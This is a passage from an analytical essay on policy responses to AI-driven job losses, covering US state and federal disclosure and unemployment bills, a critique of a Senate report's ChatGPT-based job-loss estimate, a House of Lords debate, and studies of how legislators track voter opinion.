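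Companies mentioned AI much more readily elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI nationwide from January to November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded. New York has about 6% of US jobs, so if these cuts had been spread evenly, more than 8,000 would have been there. Some may have been too small to require a notice, and companies may not yet have carried out others. But firms also have more to gain from mentioning AI to investors than from ticking a box on a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

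| Measure | What employers must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether AI was a reason for the layoffs | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Whether AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations | Signed in September 2026; starts July 2027 |
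| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly: workers displaced, hours cut, posts left unfilled and jobs created because of AI | Passed by the legislature; no report of a signature |
| Federal Clarity Act | Quarterly: layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled posts due to AI | Not passed |
| Federal PREPARE Act | AI's role in mass layoffs, with an estimated percentage | Not passed |

California's labour agency will also have to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement and study how AI affects hiring. The second New York measure would cover listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared in early September.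 Giella's account of state rules in December does not mention it.

That bill and the federal Clarity Act are the only measures in the table that would count posts left unfilled because of AI. Counting them matters because the clearest sign of harm so far is weaker hiring of young people, which does not appear in layoff notices. An accurate count would still be hard to get, since a firm may never have advertised a job it decided not to create.

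In 2025 House Republicans proposed blocking most state and local regulation of AI for ten years. This might have stopped states from passing some of these laws, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to one.

### The July 2026 hearing and the newer bills

In March 2026, nine senators, five Democrats and four Republicans, asked federal agencies to collect better data by adding questions about AI to existing surveys. They wrote that research and news reports gave an "uncertain picture" of AI's effects, with some evidence pointing to disruption and some to job growth (Government Executive's *Fed agencies told to track AI’s impact on the workforce*). Most economists would have described the evidence similarly.

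Banks then held a hearing of his Senate employment subcommittee on 29 July, where he and Hickenlooper promoted their bill. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the four witnesses largely played down the danger of mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, thought the greatest long-term risk was that workers would lose the career paths that gave them experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which campaigns for skills-based hiring, warned that a company that automated the demanding parts of its jobs could have no one to promote to supervisor.

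The witnesses asked for better data. Palagashvili wanted the government to link firms' answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, and to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research centre in Indiana, wanted common definitions so that people could compare results. The senators heard a fair account of the evidence so far, but apparently nobody argued that displacement would be faster and more severe, as Amodei and some other AI company heads expect.

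The proposals became more ambitious later in the year, although many still centred on training, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) noted. In April, Warner and the Republican Ted Budd proposed the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), under which AI providers and their business customers could volunteer data on how much people used AI for tasks such as writing, coding and translation. In September, Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed that the companies benefiting most from AI pay for a federal trust fund for workers (Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026)).

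Wyden introduced a bill on unemployment insurance on 23 October. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported that it would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of worker, and let benefits last 52 weeks, up from a maximum of 26 now, when unemployment reached 8.5%. The longer benefits would not start at 4.0% unemployment; about 15 million people would have to be out of work first. They would start at the 10–20% unemployment in Amodei's forecast.

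A rule of this kind avoids two problems with the other bills. Congress does not have to decide in advance whether the pessimists are right, because the extra money is paid only if unemployment rises, and no one has to show that AI caused a particular layoff. But if overall unemployment stayed low, the rule would do nothing for graduates who couldn't find a first job. Its sponsors were also all Democrats, whereas the main data bills had support from both parties.

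Sanders went furthest. Over the summer he suggested that the government take a share in AI companies and use it to send Americans $1,000 each year. He also wrote a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency that threatened "many millions of jobs". *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency, and that the bill had not moved since going to committee in September.

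Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse. The House version of the Clarity Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in June, has not yet passed. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill, and after the Democrats' victory in November he is due to chair the Senate committee responsible for labour.

### Sanders's figure of nearly 100 million jobs

The most alarming official estimate of job losses comes from a report that the Senate HELP Committee's Democratic staff had already written for Sanders. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (October 2025) predicts that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. This is more than 60% of all jobs in the country, compared with the 47% that Frey and Osborne had classed as high risk.

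The staff gave ChatGPT the federal government's descriptions of jobs across the whole economy and asked it to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. They then reported the results as jobs replaced, including 89% of jobs for fast-food and counter workers, 64% for accountants and 47% for truck drivers.

It is reasonable to have a language model rate tasks. A model can apply the same instructions to thousands of descriptions far more cheaply than a panel of experts can, and researchers can compare a sample of its ratings with those of people who know the work. If the two agree, the model's ratings give a useful estimate of exposure. They could show, for instance, that AI could take over more of a bookkeeper's work than a nurse's.

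ChatGPT's estimate, like any estimate of exposure, can't show how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs. ChatGPT was also trained on human writing, including many predictions that machines will take jobs, so its answer is not independent evidence for those predictions. A different question or a newer model could produce a very different total.

The report's numbers look far more exact than they can be. For example, it predicts the loss of 3,310,372 fast-food and counter jobs. Its percentages also work out to about 3.9 million home health aides and another 3.9 million personal care aides nationwide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the two occupations together and finds about 4 million workers, so the staff seem to have counted the same people twice. Correcting this would take only a million or so off the total, but the mistake was easy to find in a table of 20 occupations, and the full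 estimate covers hundreds, so it may contain others.

About half of the losses in that table are in mainly physical jobs, such as stocking shelves, cleaning, nursing and driving trucks. The estimate therefore depends on rapid progress in robots as well as chatbots. The report cites Amodei's forecast in support, but he was talking about entry-level office work.

The staff disclosed that they had used ChatGPT. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the estimate "one potential future" in which companies pushed ahead aggressively. But the report's subtitle gives the number without those reservations, and Gioino also omitted them 14 months later, when she recalled the report as a warning that AI could wipe out nearly 100 million jobs.

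The report's remedies do not depend much on its estimate of job losses. It calls for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, worker-elected directors on company boards and much higher union membership. Sanders had campaigned for stronger unions and labour laws for years, and a reader could support or oppose the remedies whether AI eliminates 100 million jobs or 1 million. Two less prominent proposals are closer to what other politicians later took up: requiring employers to disclose when layoffs are due to automation, as California will from July 2027, and broadening unemployment insurance, as Wyden proposed a year later.

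The report is good evidence that Sanders took the risk seriously and wanted others to do so, but poor evidence of how large the risk is. The PREPARE Act would use a language model's forecast much more sensibly, as one of several that officials could check against actual outcomes.

### The British government's answers

On 25 February 2026, the day Sanders gave a Senate speech on AI and robotics, members of the House of Lords questioned the British government about AI and jobs. Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour member, opened by asking how the government would speed up its AI Security Institute's research into how changes in the labour market could threaten economic stability, according to *AI* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

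Lord Leong, answering for the government, said it was "planning for all possible outcomes". It had launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which would work across departments with the institute's support and monitor effects on the labour market "in real time". He later said the unit would work with businesses and academics and adapt programmes to different regions' strengths.

Pitkeathley was not satisfied, and said the government did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI eliminated jobs much faster than new ones appeared. He cited estimates of net job losses of around 8%, which would be about 2.7 million jobs in Britain. He also said that AI's abilities in some fields were doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate they would grow eightfold in two years, although this would not mean eight times as many job losses. He suggested that the government "stress-test" its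 assumptions, as regulators do when they check whether a bank would survive a severe recession.

Leong replied that Pitkeathley was right to be concerned, and that the government would train 10 million workers in AI skills. He said the unit would provide evidence for a "proactive national response", but not whether anyone had tested the scenario or would. Training may well help workers whose jobs change, but Pitkeathley had asked what would happen if there weren't enough new jobs for workers to move into.

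Six other members spoke, from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Church of England. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, doubted whether an institute set up to study the dangers of advanced AI had the expertise to study the labour market, and asked whether it was consulting unions. In reply, Leong named businesses, academics and "social philosophers", but not unions. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, called the effect on young people's recruitment urgent and quoted a former Google executive as saying that entry-level jobs in law, consulting and software were already contracting. Leong accepted that AI would replace some work but said it would also create new jobs, and that children would learn about AI at school.

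Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said that applicants now use AI to send out huge numbers of applications and employers use AI to reject them, a problem the American bills barely address. He thought fixing recruitment might be the quickest way to improve people's chances of finding work. Leong pointed to government guidance on the responsible use of AI in hiring.

The exchange shows that some members knew the main arguments and that a minister had prepared an answer. It is weaker evidence about Parliament as a whole, because members of the Lords choose whether to take part in such questions, and the seven who spoke were probably more interested than most. They are also unelected, so their concern may not reflect pressure from voters.

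### Measuring first, and planning later

Britain acted faster in one respect, because ministers could create a unit without passing a law, whereas the American bills need the agreement of both chambers and the president. But the US executive branch had taken a similar step. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* explains that President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The PREPARE Act would write the hub into law for four years and require it to plan for "a range of potential artificial intelligence impact levels", which is close to what Pitkeathley wanted from the British unit.

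The American proposals are more detailed, which makes it easier to hold politicians to them. A voter can look up which layoffs the Clarity Act covers or when Wyden's longer benefits would start. Leong's promise to plan for all outcomes came with no date, published scenario or other way to tell whether the government had kept it. But most of the American sponsors had only a bill, while his government was in a position to carry out its programme for 10 million workers.

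Both governments have reason to start with measurement, since nobody yet knows how much AI has contributed to the weak hiring of young people. GovAI warns in its brief on the six bills that overreacting could waste money and underpreparing could leave workers without help. But the PREPARE Act's rule on layoff notices would start a year after the bill passed, and its study of help for displaced workers could take two years. If the bill passed in January 2027, Congress might not have the study until January 2029. If Amodei's deadline of May 2030 is right, legislators who waited until then would have about 16 months to design a programme, pass it and get it running.

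## Whether informed voters change what representatives do

Legislators might act sooner on AI and jobs if they expected voters to reward them for it. They would have to know what voters want, and voters would have to notice what they did. Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly on subjects other than AI. Legislators seem to respond when they learn what their constituents think, but they often misjudge it badly.

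### Telling legislators what their constituents want

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted.

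Because the researchers chose the legislators at random, receiving the results must have led them to vote more as their constituents wished. Legislators who had already guessed their district's opinion correctly learned nothing new, so the effect probably came from those who had guessed wrong or were unsure. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually manage to be. The results may instead have made legislators feel watched, since a future opponent could use the same numbers against them.

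The information did not need to be very precise. If the respondents were spread evenly over the state's 70 House districts, each district had about 150, for a margin of error of about eight points. A state legislator could learn roughly what their district thinks about an AI bill from a survey that a university or newspaper could afford.

The effect would be most likely to carry over to an AI bill if the bill was about to come to a vote, voters understood it well enough to hold a steady opinion, and party leaders had not already told members how to vote. A state bill requiring employers to disclose layoffs due to AI might qualify. A federal bill that never leaves committee would not, because most members never vote on it. It also would not help a legislator much to learn only that most voters want politicians to intervene on AI.

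The experiment also did not test whether the constituents were well informed. Legislators responded to what people wanted, and would presumably have done so even if those people had misunderstood the proposals.

### How wrong legislators can be about their districts

In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron asked roughly 1,800 state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies (*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, 2018). They compared these estimates with the views of residents of the same districts in a national survey of 56,200 people. The table shows the averages for five of the policies.

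| Policy | Residents who agreed | Politicians' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Abortion always available by choice | 55% | 46% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Police questioning anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. The errors were about as large among sitting legislators and candidates in close races, who had the most reason to find out, as among other politicians. Politicians knew which districts were more liberal than others, but their estimates were too conservative almost everywhere.

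Broockman and Skovron think part of the reason is that some constituents are more likely than others to contact their legislators. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House. A legislator who hears mostly from one side may mistake its views for the whole district's. The researchers did not test this explanation with an experiment, and they note that the bias could shrink or reverse if different people became active.

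None of the questions was about AI, so the study can't show whether legislators overestimate or underestimate concern about it. But guns and abortion had been in the news for decades, and legislators were still wrong by 9 to 36 points. They have had much less time to learn what voters think about AI. In an August 2025 interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, said that lawmakers of both parties found it hard to know what the public wanted on AI but had a somewhat better idea of what the companies wanted.

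Legislators who hear about AI mostly from the industry could fail to realise that their district is very worried about jobs, while those who hear mostly from people who have lost work could overestimate the worry. A national poll would not convince them otherwise, since a legislator can always believe that their district is different.

### Tweets by the public and by Congress

Attention to AI is easier to track than opinion about it, because people leave a dated record of their attention on social media. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, to test whether members paid more attention to AI when the public did.

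Comparing the public's and Congress's total tweets about AI over time could be misleading. If both groups tweeted more each year, the totals would rise together even if neither group influenced the other. Schiff therefore counted tweets by week and, in most of the analysis, looked at changes from one week to the next. For example, the public might go from 30,000 tweets to 36,000 while Congress goes from six to eight. If the two counts tend to rise and fall in the same weeks, there is probably some connection between them. The method, known as ARIMA, also accounts for the effect one unusual week can have on the next, which could otherwise make a chance pattern look meaningful.

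When the public's tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more that week, a 22% increase over an average of 6.7. However, their total of 1,477 tweets over three years averages more than nine a week, which would make the increase about 16%. Schiff concluded that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI.

The weekly comparison cannot show which group led, because it uses tweets from the same week. When Schiff reversed the calculation, a rise in members' tweets went with a 2.4% rise in the public's, which was also statistically significant. The gap between 22% and 2.4% does not establish that influence ran mainly from the public to Congress, because the same correlation produces a larger percentage for a small, erratic count of tweets than for a large, steady one. A news story could also have prompted both groups to tweet.

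Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, is better suited to the question. It predicts the public's and Congress's tweets from both groups' tweets over the previous two weeks, along with the number of New York Times articles about AI. The public's tweets accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's, while Congress's tweets had no such influence on the public's. However, when Schiff applied the simpler method using only the public's tweets from earlier weeks, the effects were not significant. The public may have led Congress, but the evidence is not strong.

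### What counted as economics

Schiff also found that the public's influence was significant for tweets about innovation and the economy, but not for those about ethics or international competition. But the study does not show that Congress listens when people talk about jobs.

Schiff sorted the tweets by keyword. Words such as "growth", "invest", "business" and "productivity" marked a tweet as about innovation. Words beginning with "unemploy" or "displac" marked it as about ethics, as did words about privacy, bias and human rights. The tweet "AI will take my job" would have fit neither category, because it contains none of the keywords. The economic tweets associated with more attention from Congress were therefore mostly about AI's promise for business.

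The difference between economics and ethics is also less clear than it sounds. A one-standard-deviation rise in the public's tweets about innovation was associated with 20% more such tweets from Congress, compared with 13% for ethics. Both the ethics result and the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. In a sample Schiff checked by hand, the keywords caught 95% of the public's tweets about innovation but only 70% of those about ethics. Missing that many ethics tweets would tend to hide a connection between what the public and Congress tweeted.

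Members of Congress became much more interested in the ethics of AI during these years, without much prompting from the public. The share of their tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Experts, campaigners or journalists may have influenced this change more than voters did.

People who tweet about AI also differ from voters in general. Schiff expected them to be younger, better educated and more often male, though people who contact politicians are unrepresentative too. Tweeting takes a politician almost no effort. Even if the public did cause members to mention AI more often, that would not show that any of them sponsored a bill or changed a vote.

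### State laws when unemployment rises

Parinandi and his co-authors identified 181 AI bills introduced in state legislatures and found that from 2018 to 2022, states were less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment or inflation rose. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Parinandi took this to mean that lawmakers did not want voters to blame them for policies that might seem to eliminate jobs.

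If so, lawmakers were responding to voters before voters had said anything. But some of the bills were meant to attract data centres and others to protect people from unfair algorithms, and lawmakers would have had reason to avoid only the first kind. The pandemic also caused unemployment to soar in 2020, when legislatures had more urgent things to do than pass laws on AI. The finding is therefore a poor guide to what lawmakers would do if AI caused the unemployment.

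Parinandi expected a more serious debate once economic disruption reached professionals, because they have more money and political influence than the factory workers whom earlier disruptions affected most. This is plausible, since what legislators do depends heavily on who contacts them. If so, representatives might respond to the fears of lawyers and programmers sooner than to those of call-centre staff, whose jobs AI also threatens.

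### What voters want done about layoffs

Legislators who know that voters are worried also need to know what voters want done. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues studied these preferences among about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. They described the results for general readers in *The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), which Vandenbroeck later reposted.

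The researchers wrote 81 scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed prices and jobs. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by a quarter. In another, prices stayed the same and a quarter of customer service jobs disappeared. In November 2023, each participant read four scenarios, all about AI or all about offshoring, and rated five possible government responses from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The researchers assigned the cause at random, so they could test whether people wanted different remedies for job losses from AI than for those from offshoring.

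Retraining was the most popular response, averaging about 4. Regulation came second and more social spending third. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2.

Republicans preferred limits on immigration to retraining, according to figures in the Foreign Affairs article. Among them, limits on immigration averaged 4.0, while retraining was roughly level with limits on trade at 3.5. These figures contradict the article's own statement that people preferred retraining regardless of party. They also contradict Northeastern University, where Magistro works, which reported that support for retraining cut across party lines and far exceeded support for the alternatives. A Republican legislator who wanted to do what Republican voters liked best would start with limits on immigration.

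All five policy responses scored above the midpoint of 3, because people could support all of them without paying for any. A legislator, however, has to choose between retraining and tax cuts, or between regulating AI and attracting a data centre. The survey shows which remedies voters like, but not which ones they would accept higher taxes for or change their vote over. It also took place a year after ChatGPT's release, before most of the evidence on weaker hiring of young people appeared.

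*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey experiment that did ask people to choose. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

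People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points. In the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and company authority. Support for regulating AI was high in all seven countries and did not vary significantly by occupation.

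Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that governments' approaches do not match what their citizens want, and that the American emphasis on innovation matches it least. That may be true of regulation in general, but "safety" in these proposals did not mean job security. Someone who wanted safe AI at work could have been thinking of dangerous machines, unfair monitoring or layoffs. Together with the earlier survey, the results suggest that voters would welcome both rules and retraining. They still leave legislators free to decide what the rules should say about jobs.

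### Rewarding politicians at elections

Legislators have more reason to help displaced workers if doing so wins votes. The Foreign Affairs article cites research by the political economist Yotam Margalit, who found that under President George W. Bush, the governing party did better in counties where a larger share of the workers who had lost their jobs qualified for retraining. Voters may have been grateful for the help, or those counties may have differed in other ways. The result also does not show that the retraining led to jobs.

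Magistro and colleagues warn that politicians' incentives can change over time. While companies still need public consent for a new technology, they and their allies have reason to promise help for people who will lose out. Once everyone depends on the technology, keeping that promise costs money and brings them little benefit, so they may drop it. If this is right, pressure from voters is more effective before large layoffs than after them, although people are likely to be angriest afterwards.

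AI has not been a major issue in American elections so far. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* (the Council on Foreign Relations article, not the Foreign Affairs one with the same title) called AI policy a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election. He noted that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest poll on the country's most important issues, but predicted that it would be the most important issue of the 2028 election. The poll may understate concern, because a voter who fears losing a job to AI might name unemployment or the economy instead. The prediction is a guess about how fast AI will affect people's lives.

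The Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, which came between those two contests, but their victory does not show what voters thought about AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters also had prices, immigration and the president to consider. Better evidence would come from surveys that asked voters for their reasons before mentioning AI, or from comparisons between districts where candidates campaigned on AI and similar districts where they did not.

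Some politicians acted as though the subject might matter. Mark Kelly proposed his fund for workers in September, and Ron Wyden introduced the bill on unemployment insurance 11 days before the vote. Others seemed more cautious, such as the Democrats whose press officers objected when NOTUS classed them as critical of AI.

Campaign money is easier to document than its effects. American political committees have to report what they raise and spend, so anyone can check how much an AI company or its opponents gave. A group's claim that its money decided a race needs separate evidence, because groups often support candidates who would have won anyway. Spending also does not show how much voters heard about AI, because an industry-funded committee that wants to defeat a critic of AI can run advertisements about crime or taxes if those work better.

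An election can also change AI policy even if few people voted because of AI. Voters who chose a Democrat because of grocery prices also helped put Bernie Sanders in line to set the agenda of the Senate's labour committee.

### Alarm, gestures and remedies

Voters who are frightened but know little about what causes job losses may reward politicians for measures that do nothing about AI. *Misattributed blame* provides some evidence for this. It used a 2016 survey of Americans and found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour limits on immigration, even after accounting for other common explanations of those views. These workers may have had good reasons for their views, but restricting trade or immigration would not stop employers from automating jobs.

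The political scientist Nicole Wu has found that telling people about automation can have the same effect. According to the Foreign Affairs article, when Americans heard that robots threatened jobs, Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats more hostile to trade. A campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks could therefore unintentionally increase support for tariffs and deportations.

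Restrictions on immigration and trade also suit politicians. A president can often deport people or raise tariffs without a new law, whereas retraining needs money from Congress. The government can announce the number of people deported or the revenue from a tariff within months, but it takes years to find out whether retraining led to jobs. People also get angry at foreigners more easily than at computer programs. Magistro and colleagues argue that the restrictions could even speed up AI's spread, because more expensive labour gives employers more reason to automate.

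Politicians can also make gestures that don't involve foreigners. New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices. The question cost the state little, and in its first year no company admitted to AI layoffs. A politician could still truthfully tell worried voters that the state had made companies disclose AI layoffs, and voters who never saw the results would have no reason to be dissatisfied.

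One reply is that voters have to press for action before experts work out the details. Few voters understand the rules of unemployment insurance or drug approval, but they can still demand that the government do something about poverty or unsafe medicines, and leave the drafting to people who know the subject. New Mexico's legislators only needed to know whether their constituents supported a proposal. Legislators would have passed very few laws if they had waited for the public to master each subject.

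The reply is strongest when sound proposals already exist and politicians are choosing between acting and doing nothing. Voters who simply want help for displaced workers could then strengthen the case for retraining or longer unemployment benefits. The reply is weaker when a useless measure is cheaper and just as popular, because general alarm gives politicians no reason to choose the better one. Among Republicans in the 81-scenario study, the most popular remedy was the one least connected to AI.

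To tell the two apart, voters would only need to know whether a measure offers anything to people who have lost jobs to AI, whether the legislature has funded it, and how many people it has helped. Journalists can report these facts in a few sentences, and voters can use them without deciding whether Amodei's forecast is right.

Accurate information may also weaken the pressure voters put on representatives, since it made people less worried in Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg's experiment. Campaigners who believe that pressure must come first therefore have a reason to prefer the most frightening forecast to the most accurate one. If that forecast proves wrong, voters may be less willing to listen to the next warning.
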